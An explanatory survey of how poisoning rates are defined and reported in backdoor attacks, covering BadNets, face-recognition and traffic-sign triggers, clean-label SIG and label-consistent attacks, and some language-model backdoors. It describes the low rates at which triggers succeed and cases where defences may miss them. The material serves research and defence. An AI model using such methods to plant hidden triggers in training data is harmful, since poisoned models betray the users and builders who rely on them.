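# Poisoning rate as a measure of backdoor strength: typical ratios in computer vision and their use for sequence and driving data

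## What a poisoning rate counts, and two meanings of backdoor strength

A backdoor is a response that a machine learning model learns from tampered training examples and gives only when an input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or manoeuvre. The poisoning rate, also called the poisoning ratio or backdoor ratio, is the share of training examples that the attacker has tampered with. In studies of image classifiers, the rate is often 10 percent and sometimes about 30 percent. Researchers who later planted backdoors in forecasting models, language models and driving systems either borrowed those figures or chose their own. Researchers also use the rate as shorthand for how strong a backdoor is, which causes confusion because they count different things under the same name and mean opposite things by "strong".

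Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs of traffic signs from the web, and an attacker has slipped in some photographs of stop signs with a small coloured square on each and the label "speed limit". The model learns to recognise ordinary signs, but it also learns to associate the square with "speed limit". On the road, it classifies unmarked stop signs correctly and labels stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. This is backdoor poisoning, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, distinguishes from attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy and from attacks that make it misclassify a few specific inputs.

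Backdoor experiments usually report two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and a good backdoor leaves it close to an unpoisoned model's. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute success only on test images from outside the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to output, because classifying a real speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign would not show that the square trigger had any effect.

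Other details of the success measure vary between papers. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, a stricter test than most. In object detection, where a model draws labelled boxes around the things in a scene, the measure can overstate the attack's success. In *BadDet+* (2026), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues found that an older attack, BadDet, had a 99 percent success rate on one detector, even though the detector still reported the true object as well in 76 percent of cases.

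The attacker in the traffic-sign example changed labels, so this is dirty-label poisoning (Guo and colleagues write "corrupted-label"). In clean-label poisoning, the tampered examples keep labels that look correct. For example, the attacker adds the square to genuine speed-limit signs. Such backdoors are harder to plant because the model can already recognise a speed-limit sign by its ordinary features. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between the trigger and those features during training.

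### What the rate divides by

Guo and colleagues write the poisoning rate as

α = P / (P + B)

where P is the number of poisoned training examples (the poison count) and B the number of benign ones. They define a per-class rate by the same fraction, taken over the examples that carry one label.

For the same images the two fractions can differ tenfold. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. Ten percent of the set is 5,000 images. Ten percent of one class is 500 images, or 1 percent of the set. If the attacker adds 5,000 poisoned images and leaves the original 50,000 in place, the set grows to 55,000 and the rate comes to 9.1 percent. (A true 10 percent would take 5,556 added images.)

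| What the attacker does to CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images | Share of the whole set | Share of the images with the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the trigger on 5,000 images from other classes and relabels them | 5,000 | 10% | 50% |
| Adds 5,000 triggered images under the target label | 5,000 | 9.1% | 50% |
| Puts the trigger on 500 images of the target class, labels unchanged | 500 | 1% | 10% |
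| Puts the trigger on every image of the target class, labels unchanged | 5,000 | 10% | 100% |

A dirty-label attack at 10 percent of the set therefore leaves half of the target label's images poisoned. A clean-label attack that alters existing images cannot exceed 10 percent of this set, because the target class has no more images to alter. If a paper gives "10 percent" without a denominator, it could mean 500 images, which is 10 percent of the target class, or 5,000, which is 10 percent of the whole set.

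Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, use separate names for the two fractions. Their "poison-rate" is the share of the target class that poisoned images replace, and their "effective-poisoning-rate" is the poisoned share of the whole training set. On a collection of flower photographs in five unequal classes, a poison-rate of 10 percent meant 67 to 98 poisoned images, depending on the target class, or an effective rate of 1.7 to 2.5 percent. The team copied images from other classes, added the trigger to the copies and used them to replace clean images in the target class. The originals stayed in their own classes. Every class kept its size, so changes in class size cannot explain the results, but the target class lost more genuine examples as the rate rose.

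Some papers change the denominator partway through. Zhu and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, but when they test their defence at rates from 1 to 50 percent, they redefine it, for clean-label attacks only, as a share of the target class. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 50 percent would then mean 25,000 images in a dirty-label attack and 2,500 in a clean-label one. They used 50 percent of the class for two clean-label attacks because 10 percent gave success rates of only 48 and 2 percent. Two other attacks in their tests add the trigger to an extra 20 or 10 percent of the images without changing their labels. The nominal rate excludes these extra images, so at 50 percent only 30 or 40 percent of the images remain untouched.

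In object detection, even the numerator of the poisoning rate differs between attacks, because one image can contain many objects. Dunnett and colleagues compared several attacks whose rates are defined differently. For BadDet and their own BadDet+, the rate is the fraction of images that contain one poisoned object. For UBA, it is the fraction of all eligible objects in the data that are poisoned. For Morph, it is the probability of inserting a triggered object into an empty cell of a grid over the scene. Curves plotted from 0 to 100 percent under these three definitions therefore have different horizontal axes. For BadDet and BadDet+, the actual rate also cannot reach the nominal one when too few images contain a suitable object.

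### Why attackers want a low rate

The simplest reason is that poisoning more data takes more resources. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) considers training data scraped or crowdsourced from many users, on platforms with moderators and sometimes with quotas per contributor. An attacker may find it easy to compromise one account, but compromising thousands means creating and maintaining them without attracting notice. The paper therefore treats the resources an attacker needs as roughly proportional to the size of the tampered subset.

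The second consideration is detection. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) describes a stealthy attack as one with a small poisoning rate and a trigger that people cannot see. How much stealth matters depends on who the attacker is. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier researchers used ratios of about 5 percent or less, assuming that the attacker was an outsider who only supplies data and has to avoid alarming the model's builder. If the attacker is the builder, that limit doesn't apply, and the whole training set could be poisoned.

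Attackers also risk damaging the model's ordinary performance, which might put off users or prompt an investigation. The measured losses are mostly small. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) poisoned between 1,000 and 4,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class and found that accuracy fell by only about 4 percent with more than 3,000 poisoned images, over 60 percent of the class. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the largest loss on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, was 3.3 percentage points, for a simple linear classifier at a 20 percent poisoning rate. At the rates most papers use, cost and the risk of inspection probably constrain an attacker more than lost accuracy does.

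A poisoning rate can also be too low for the model to learn the association. *CIS-BA* (2025), on backdoors in object detectors, describes the choice of rate as a trade-off between that failure and the risks of a high rate. In its test on one video, attack success rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off at rates above 0.9 percent.

### Two opposite uses of "strength"

Many authors treat the poisoning rate as a dose, so that a higher rate means a stronger attack. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a defence for models that write Verilog (a language for describing electronic circuits), uses "attack strength" in this sense, with average attack success rising from 45.5 percent at a 1 percent rate to 97.0 percent at a 10 percent rate. Zhu and colleagues likewise raised the rate to 10 percent "for a stronger attack" when a 1 percent rate failed on two of the image models they tested.

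Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the word the other way round. For them strength is one of the things an attacker may aim for when designing a backdoor, and it means reducing the amount of poisoning that the backdoor needs. An attack that works at 0.1 percent is stronger than one that needs 10 percent. (They also look for the lowest rate at which backdoor accuracy rises sharply, the resistance point, but treat it as a property of the training pipeline.)

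An attack at a 30 percent poisoning rate is therefore strong in the first sense, but weak in the second if it needed all 30 percent. Zhu and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. They attribute a result at a 1 percent rate to the "weak attack strength" of two attacks, which refers to dose, and a few paragraphs later they say that the constraints on clean-label attacks limit their strength, which refers to the kind of attack.

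"Trigger strength" is a third quantity, easily confused with backdoor strength. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, use the term for the amplitude of the trigger in the training images, which an attacker can vary without changing the poisoning rate. With 5 percent of the images poisoned and the test-time trigger fixed, the attack's success against a standard image network rose to a peak and then fell as the training trigger grew more intense. They also derive a formula for a much simpler model, with squared loss, in which a larger poisoned fraction can raise or lower the model's alignment with the trigger, depending on the trigger's amplitude. Poisoning more images usually increased the attack's success in the experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

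### Why one point cannot rank two attacks

A rate–success curve plots attack success against poisoning rate with everything else held fixed. In the dose sense, an attack gets stronger as it moves along its own curve. In the other sense, the stronger attack is the one whose curve rises at a lower rate. Take two attacks with invented figures:

| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
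| Success of attack A | 40% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| Success of attack B | 2% | 10% | 50% | 98% | 99% |

At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, A has a much higher success rate than B. At 10 percent B's is higher, and the two are equal somewhere between 3 and 10 percent. Comparing the lowest poisoning rates that work doesn't settle which is stronger either, because the result depends on the success rate required. For 50 percent success, A needs less than 1 percent of the data to be poisoned and B needs 3 percent. For 90 percent success, B needs somewhat less than 10 percent, and A never reaches that level.

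Measured curves differ about as much as these do. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested one attack at seven poisoning rates from 0.5 to 10 percent. On IMDB film reviews, attack success was already close to 100 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 or 2 percent. On a hate-speech dataset, it rose from zero to only 60 percent over the whole range, with smaller gains above a poisoning rate of 5 percent. Clean accuracy stayed near 90 percent throughout.

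The poisoning rate stops being informative once attack success is near its maximum. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, backdoors succeeded on 97 to 100 percent of triggered images at every rate tested, for both handwritten digits and clothing. Only tests at lower rates could show which classifier resists better.

Attacks with the same poisoning rate can differ widely in success. With 10 percent of the target class poisoned, Truong and colleagues measured average success on CIFAR-10 from 6 to 90 percent, depending on the trigger and the network. For one network, success rose from 27 to 73 percent when the same number of poisoned images came from all the other classes instead of just one. When they varied the rate, a faint wave pattern across the whole image was extremely effective with 2 percent of the class poisoned (0.2 percent of the training set),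 while a randomly placed square reached middling success only at rates they call impractically high.

The ranking of two attacks can also change with the model. On the DINO detector, Dunnett and colleagues found that BadDet needed higher poisoning rates than BadDet+ to suppress the true label equally well. On the YOLOv5 detector, BadDet generally did better than BadDet+ at the lower rates, but it reduced ordinary detection accuracy more.

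## BadNets and the 10 percent convention in image classification

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks and reported that one attack worked with "only 10%" of the training images poisoned. Much of the later work on image classifiers uses similar rates. But the attacker in *BadNets* trains the model and could have poisoned any share of the data unnoticed. For an attacker who only contributes data, the first measured poisoning rates, also from 2017, were about 0.01%.

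### An attacker who runs the training

Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud service to do it or download a finished model. In Gu and colleagues' main scenario, the user sends a trainer the design of a network and gets back the trained weights. The user accepts the model if it reaches a set accuracy on labelled images the user has kept aside. A malicious trainer therefore wants a model that passes this check and misbehaves only when the trigger appears. The trainer may add images, relabel them, change the learning rate or write the weights by hand to produce such a model.

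Earlier research on poisoning typically assumed that the attacker could influence a fixed proportion of the data but could not change the training algorithm. Gu and colleagues considered this assumption sensible for models that are cheap to train, since people rarely outsource that training, but dropped it for deep networks.

An attacker who runs the training can add poisoned images with almost no effort, and the user never sees the tampered data. The only remaining constraint is accuracy on ordinary images, which the user does check. The attacker can therefore raise the poisoning rate until the validation score drops, and doesn't need to find the lowest rate that works.

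### Three proportions on handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which the unpoisoned network was 99.5 percent accurate. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in normal images. Gu and colleagues picked a random share of the training images and added copies of them, with the trigger and a new label, to the training set. They tried all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another, and also an "all-to-all" attack that raised every digit's label by one.

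BadNets reports error rates, whereas later papers report attack success rates. The backdoor error is the share of triggered images that do not get the attacker's label, so an error of 1 percent is an attack success rate of 99 percent. Across the 90 single-digit attacks with the one-pixel trigger, the backdoor error never exceeded 0.09 percent, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the unpoisoned network's. The all-to-all attack had a backdoor error of 0.56 percent and a clean error of 0.48 percent, slightly below the unpoisoned network's 0.50 percent.

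The 10 percent figure comes from a single chart, which shows the clean error and the backdoor error with 10, 33 and 50 percent of the samples backdoored. As the proportion rises, the clean error goes up and the backdoor error goes down. Gu and colleagues give no figures for the individual points, but the chart's error scale runs only from 0.5 to 1.1 percent, so the backdoor worked on roughly 99 percent of triggered digits at all three proportions. Ten percent was the lowest proportion on the chart, and higher proportions barely improved the backdoor's success rate. The experiment gives no reason to think that 5 percent or 1 percent would have failed.

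The three values are probably unevenly spaced because the attacker adds triggered copies of images to the training set. Adding one copy of every image makes the enlarged set 50 percent poisoned, one copy for every two images makes it 33 percent, and one for every nine makes it 10 percent. If so, this method can reach at most 50 percent, and a 10 percent poisoning rate on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, requires about 6,700 added copies.

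In some cases Gu and colleagues had to change the step size (how far the weights move at each update) and the batch size (how many images go into each update) before training would converge. They point out that their attacker is allowed to do this, but someone who only supplies images is not. This limits how far the result carries over to an attacker who only supplies images, for whom 10 percent is neither a minimum nor a guarantee of success.

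### Traffic signs without a stated rate

The second case study used a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Its training data came from a US collection of 8,612 images. The triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The attack made the detector classify stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs.

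| | Unpoisoned | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 12 points. This loss doesn't show up in the averages, but a user who checked each class separately might well notice it. A second version of the attack gave the poisoned images random wrong labels, and the resulting detector classified only 1.3 percent of triggered signs correctly, compared with 82.0 percent for the unpoisoned detector. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored detector labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

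*BadNets* gives no poisoning rate for any of these detectors. Using its 10 percent figure for a driving task means relying on a result about handwritten digits.

The traffic-sign experiments also give "backdoor strength" another meaning. Gu and colleagues considered a user who downloads the US detector and retrains its last layers on Swedish signs. The Swedish model was 61.6 percent accurate on triggered signs, against 70.2 percent for a Swedish model built from a clean original. To widen that gap, they took the neurons in the US model that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by a factor k, which they called "backdoor strength". At k = 20, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent on triggered signs and from 74.9 to 68.3 percent on clean signs. At k = 100, it was 30.8 percent on triggered signs and 59.4 percent on clean signs. This method strengthens the backdoor without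 poisoning more images, but the attacker must be able to edit the model's weights.

### Fifty-seven photographs in 600,000

A few months later, Xinyun Chen and colleagues studied the outside attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the training data and can only add a few images, perhaps as a dishonest member of a data-collection team. They consider the *BadNets* assumption that the attacker controls both the model and the data less realistic. They also object to earlier studies that poisoned about 20 percent of the training set, because deep networks need so much data that poisoning this share would be impractical.

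The target was a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues reported how many images they added, and the third column gives those counts as rates.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Share of 600,000 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular photograph | 5 | 0.0008% | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | 0.0095% | about 90% |
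| Black-framed glasses, large, made faint in the training images | 57 | 0.0095% | 7% |
| Random-noise pattern blended into the image | 115 | 0.019% | 97% |
| Any of the glasses, made faint in the training images | 577 | 0.096% | over 90% |

The five-image result is the least comparable to *BadNets*, because the team tested it only on that one photograph and 20 slightly noisy versions of it. The sunglasses are a trigger in the usual sense, since they work on many faces. They worked at about a thousandth of the poisoning rate in the *BadNets* chart. At 10 percent, the attacker would have had to add about 60,000 pictures to the collection.

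Part of that thousandfold gap comes from the number of classes. With 1,283 people and 600,000 images, the average person has about 470 images, though the number varies widely. For a person with that average, 57 more images under their name make up roughly 11 percent of their class. A 10 percent dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10 reaches 50 percent of the target class, so the gap measured per class is only about a factor of five.

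The figure of 600,000 also includes images set aside for testing and for making the poisoned samples, so the network trained on fewer. To even out the classes, the training procedure drew 90 images per person, 115,470 in total, in each pass through the data. The counts that Chen and colleagues tested (57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154) are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 percent of that total, rounded down, so they probably chose the counts as percentages of one pass.

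The number of poisoned images needed also depends on the trigger and the network. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on a second face network, whose earlier layers had already been trained on other, clean pictures, so that only the last layer learned from the poisoned set. The attack succeeded 93 percent of the time with 1,154 poisoned images when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty cartoon, and 99.9 percent of the time with 11 when it was the random-noise pattern. The poisoning rate that worked therefore differed about a hundredfold between two triggers on the same network and data.

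High rates would expose the outside attacker in another way, because dirty-label images are visibly mislabelled. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned 100 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.2 percent. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would have included fewer than one on average. At a rate of 10 percent, a random 300 would include about 30 images with the trigger and the wrong label, so the ranking would be unnecessary. The trainer in *BadNets* doesn't have this problem because the user never sees the training set.

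### How 10 percent became a habit

Most of the backdoor papers that Cinà and colleagues surveyed used rates of 10 percent or more. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) counts 32 backdoor papers in that survey, of which 20 altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, 12 altered less than 10 percent, and none altered more than 30 percent. The 10 to 30 percent range is too wide to show how many used exactly 10 percent. Some image studies use rates of about 30 percent for particular reasons, such as confining the poisoning to one class.

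The same study asked 271 people who work with AI how much of their training data comes from public sources, as a rough measure of how much an outsider could alter. Thirty percent said none, and another 20 percent said less than a tenth. The study estimated that at most 11 percent were in the 10 to 30 percent range, which was the least common in practice but the one researchers had studied most. The measure is imperfect because companies may filter the data they download. A fifth of the participants also did not answer the question. Still, the survey does not support the idea that 10 to 30 percent is a typical real-world exposure.

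Papers and code that use 10 percent tend not to say why. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, from September 2026, follows what it calls the general BadNets framework at 5, 10 and 20 percent without justifying the rates. It also relabels existing images, whereas Gu and colleagues added copies, so the same percentage is a slightly different quantity. Zhu and colleagues also used 10 percent as their usual setting. One small open-source implementation of BadNets sets the poisoned fraction to 0.1 by default, without explanation. The BadNets example in *BackdoorBox* (2023), a toolbox of attacks and defences, uses 0.05 instead.

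Researchers who do give reasons mostly end up somewhere else:

- *SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger designs, used 0.5 to 2 percent, on the grounds that a backdoor should disturb the original task as little as possible and that large rates can be unrealistic given how much data modern systems need.
- *BaDExpert* (2023), on a method for detecting triggered inputs, set the rate attack by attack. The BadNets trigger got 0.3 percent. An attack called SIG got 2 percent "to achieve a considerable ASR", and WaNet got 5 percent because that was the recommended configuration. Only one attack in its list, TrojanNN, ran at 10 percent.
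- *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) used the lowest rate that gave each attack about 90 percent success.

The last rule is the easiest to defend as a general practice because it makes attacks comparable by their results. Researchers then measure the poisoning rate for each attack instead of copying it.

Neither *BadNets* nor any of these works argues that 10 percent is the right rate for a data-only attacker. The number predates *BadNets*, which cites a 2016 result by Shen and colleagues on collaborative learning, where poisoning "just 10%" of the data caused a model to misclassify a target class 99 percent of the time. That attack had no trigger, and a routine accuracy check would have exposed it. The most likely explanation for the default is habit. Ten percent is a round number, it worked in the best-known paper, and reusing it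 keeps new results comparable with old ones. It is also the highest rate in the range used by BackdoorBench, a popular benchmark.

Convenience could be a reason too, since a high rate makes sure that the attack succeeds before anyone tests a defence against it. For the BadNets trigger, however, 10 percent is far more than that requires. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, includes measurements on CIFAR-10 at six rates:

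| Poisoning rate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 98.7% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.5% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 88.1% |

Raising the poisoning rate from 1 to 10 percent increased attack success by 1.3 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Raising it further only hurt the attacker. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) used the same kind of trigger on the same dataset and reached 91.8 percent success with 50 poisoned images (0.1 percent) and 98.4 percent with 500. That attack selects which images to poison, so an attacker who picks them at random may do somewhat worse.

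The poisoning rate can also affect how easily a defence detects a backdoor. BAN checks for a gap between the loss for presumed benign features and the loss for suspected backdoor features. At a 10 percent poisoning rate, the losses were 0.35 for the benign features and 2.06 for the suspect ones. At 1 percent they were 0.38 and 0.17, so the suspect features no longer had the higher loss. BAN still cut the attack's success rate to below 3 percent at both poisoning rates, but a defence that relied more heavily on the gap could detect the backdoor at 10 percent and miss it at 1 percent.

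## Why some image backdoors use about 30 percent: one-class poisoning and harder triggers

The 30 percent figure comes partly from an attack that poisons a single class of images. In a dataset with ten equal classes, 30 percent of one class is 3 percent of the data, less than the 10 percent in *BadNets*. Other high rates come from backdoors with complicated triggers, such as physical objects, or complicated responses. These backdoors tend to need more examples than simple ones, but some published rates are high mainly because the attacker controlled the training and had no reason to use fewer poisoned examples.

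### Thirty percent of one class

In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) altered only images of the target class and kept their labels, which avoids the visible mislabelling of dirty-label attacks. If the target class is the handwritten digit 3, the attacker adds a faint signal to a fraction α of the 3s before training. Adding the same signal to another digit, such as a 7, should then make the trained network output "3". Later papers call this attack SIG.

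The attacker needs α to be large enough that the network learns to label images with the signal as 3s, but small enough that it still learns to recognize 3s without the signal. If α is too large, the network relies too much on the signal, and its accuracy on ordinary 3s drops.

The first tests used MNIST, which has about 6,000 training images of each digit. The signal was a brightness ramp that adds *j*Δ/*m* to every pixel in column *j* of an image *m* columns wide. With Δ = 30, people can't see the ramp against the dark background of these images, but a network detects it easily. At test time, the attacker can use a stronger ramp than the one in the training images. The table gives attack success in percent for four target digits, first with a test-time Δ of 30 and then with 60. The image counts and shares of the whole training set are calculated from the class size.

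| Share of target class | Poisoned images | Share of MNIST | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 2% | 77 / 91 | 23 / 34 | 28 / 45 | 67 / 86 |
| 30% | 1,800 | 3% | 71 / 88 | 67 / 86 | 49 / 77 | 73 / 88 |
| 40% | 2,400 | 4% | 85 / 96 | 69 / 88 | 70 / 86 | 91 / 99 |

With 20 percent of the class poisoned, the attack worked well for two of the digits and poorly for the other two, and success fell rapidly at lower rates. With 30 percent poisoned and the stronger ramp, the attack reached at least 77 percent success for all four. That may be why Barni and colleagues used 30 percent in their main example, though they don't give a reason. Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97 percent even with 40 percent of the class poisoned.

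Strengthening the ramp at test time raised success, as did poisoning more images. With 30 percent of the class poisoned, the average success rate over the four digits was 65 percent with the weaker test-time ramp and 85 percent with the stronger one. Poisoning another 600 images and keeping the weaker ramp gave 79 percent. The attacker can use the stronger ramp without changing the training, because it never appears in the training data. The fall from 77 to 71 percent for the digit 2 suggests that differences of a few points between rows mean little.

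The second test used 16 kinds of German traffic sign, with about 1,000 training images of each. The team replaced the ramp with a pattern of faint waves, because a ramp is hard to detect in detailed photographs. They poisoned 20 percent of the target class, which is about 200 images or 1.25 percent of the training set. With a danger sign as the target, the attack succeeded 26 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how strong the waves were at test time. These figures are averages over only the seven signs that were easiest to attack, so the average over all 15 other signs would be lower. Raising α did not help much, so the weak signal was probably a bigger obstacle than the number of poisoned images.

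Barni and colleagues conclude that an attacker who keeps the labels correct must corrupt a percentage of samples "an order of magnitude larger" than one who changes them. They compare their attack with a 2018 attack by Liao and colleagues, which changed labels and succeeded with 1 to 4 percent of the samples corrupted. But Barni and colleagues' percentage, α, is a share of one class, and their digit attack altered only 2 to 4 percent of the whole set. They don't say whether Liao and colleagues' figure is a share of one class or of the whole set. If it is a share of the whole set, the two attacks needed about the same amount of poisoning, and the tenfold gap comes from the different denominators.

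The same conversion explains the 2 percent rate that *BaDExpert* uses for SIG. With ten classes of equal size, 2 percent of the whole dataset is 20 percent of one class, which is the lowest share used in the digit experiments.

### Why clean labels need more images

The size of the training updates shows the advantage that an image's ordinary features have over the trigger. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy loss, under which each example raises the score of its own label in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network currently gives that label.

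Suppose a photograph of a horse has a trigger in the corner and the label "horse". Once the network recognises horses, *p* might be 0.99, so the push is 0.01. If the attacker instead puts the trigger on a photograph of a ship and labels it "horse", *p* might be 0.01 and the push 0.99, about a hundred times as large. The trigger is also the only thing in the ship photograph that predicts the label, so training strengthens the link between trigger and label.

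Tsipras and colleagues tested attacks with correct and changed labels on CIFAR-10, which makes the comparison fairer than the one with Liao and colleagues. They put the small corner pattern from *BadNets* only on images that already had the target label. With 25 percent of the class poisoned (1,250 images, or 2.5 percent of the set), the attack exceeded 50 percent success for only one of the ten classes. When they changed the labels, a *BadNets*-style attack was very effective with about 75 images (0.15 percent of the set), roughly one-seventeenth as many.

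The digit attack succeeded at similar shares of the class, probably because the ramp was easier to learn than a corner pattern. The ramp covers the whole image and stands out to a network against a plain dark background, so the network can learn it early in training, before it recognises the digits well. However, the experiments used different networks and data, so the trigger may not explain the whole difference.

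Tsipras and colleagues then looked for a way to succeed with fewer images. If clean-label poisoning fails because the images are too easy to classify, making them harder should help. They did this in two ways before adding the trigger:

- They used a generative network, which builds images from points in a compressed space, to blend each image slightly towards one from another class.
- They made small pixel changes, calculated to mislead a separately trained classifier.

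Both methods kept the changes small enough that the labels still looked right to a person. The second method worked better. With 75 altered images, 1.5 percent of the class, it had a success rate above 50 percent for half of the classes. The dirty-label attack used the same number of images and was more reliable.

Measurements during training support this explanation. The network's loss on the poisoned images was low throughout, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high. The network had learned to classify these images by the trigger rather than by their ordinary features.

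In one experiment, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images made the attack more effective, but adding a lot made it fail. A heavily blurred or noisy image has almost no usable features besides the trigger, so the network can learn to classify it with only a weak association between the trigger and the label. That association is too weak at test time, when the trigger has to override the features of a normal image.

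The attack also needed more images when the team made it more realistic by using a fainter trigger and standard data augmentation, in which the training program randomly flips and crops the images. Augmentation made a pattern in one corner almost useless, so they repeated it in all four corners. This version worked with at least 300 poisoned images, which is 6 percent of the class or 0.6 percent of the training set. As with the ramp, a stronger trigger at test time raised the success rate. Wherever the faint trigger had succeeded more than 20 percent of the time, a fully visible one almost always succeeded.

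Later researchers sometimes used higher rates. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a defence for models trained on collected data, reran the label-consistent attack with 25 percent of the target class poisoned, about four times the share that had been enough in the original experiments. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 but 61 percent on Fashion-MNIST. The defence reduced these success rates to 12 and 11 percent. A high poisoning rate is reasonable for testing a defence, because stopping an attack that barely works is weak evidence that the defence is effective, but results at that rate don't show how much poisoning the attack needs.

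### Complex and physical triggers

A complicated trigger, like clean labels, can raise the poisoning rate. A fixed pattern in a corner looks the same in every poisoned image, so a network can learn it from a few examples. A real object, such as a pair of glasses, looks different depending on distance, angle and lighting, so the network has to learn to ignore those differences. The attacker may also want a more complex response than one fixed wrong label, such as one that depends on both the trigger and the rest of the input. The network then has to learn a second task, which takes more examples than linking a trigger to one label.

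Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov collected the poisoning percentages reported for 15 attacks. They divided the attacks into stealthy ones, which hide the trigger or keep labels plausible, and functional ones, which use complex triggers or responses.

| Stealthy attack | Reported rate | Functional attack | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 0.05% | Rotation | 1% |
| Sleeper | 0.1% | Marksman | 5% |
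| Sentiment (text) | 0.5% | Composite | 8.3% |
| Refool | 1% | Dynamic | 10% |
| Clean image | 1.5% | Physical | 33% |
| BadNL (text) | 3% | LLM Spinning (text) | 50% |
| Poison-ink | 3% | | |
| BadNets | 10% | | |
| Sample-specific | 10% | | |

The median poisoning rate is 1.5 percent for the stealthy attacks and about 9 percent for the functional ones, and the two highest rates are both for functional attacks. One of these, 50 percent, is for an attack on language models that adds an extra task, such as giving the output a particular sentiment when the trigger appears. Sample-specific attacks use 10 percent and hide a different trigger in every image, so the network has to learn how the triggers are made. These rates broadly fit the idea that complicated backdoors need more data.

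There are exceptions in both directions. The rotation attack, whose trigger is a rotated image, used only 1 percent. *BadNets* used 10 percent with a very simple trigger, but tested nothing lower. The clean-label attack Narcissus used 0.05 percent. If that is a share of CIFAR-10, it comes to 25 images, or 0.5 percent of one class, far below the 30 percent that Barni and colleagues used. Clean labels alone therefore don't explain a rate of 30 percent, and the design of the trigger matters at least as much.

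The table also mixes attackers with different powers and does not say what each rate is a percentage of. The clearest example of the mixing is the 33 percent for a physical trigger. Elsewhere in their paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list the source cited for that rate, which is also the source of the Backdoors101 framework for backdoor experiments, among attacks that modify the loss function during training. Such an attacker is in the same position as the trainer in *BadNets*. They also describe the works behind the Dynamic and Marksman entries as using gradient information from the model. So three of the six functional rates come from attackers who do more than supply data, and the 33 percent is poor evidence that a data supplier would need to poison a third of the training set.

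*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), a study of physical triggers in face recognition, also used a high rate. After testing how success varied with the rate, the researchers used an "injection rate" of 0.25 for their main comparison of triggers. They averaged the results over attacks targeting each of ten people. Earrings failed as a trigger, so even a high rate does not guarantee success with a poor trigger.

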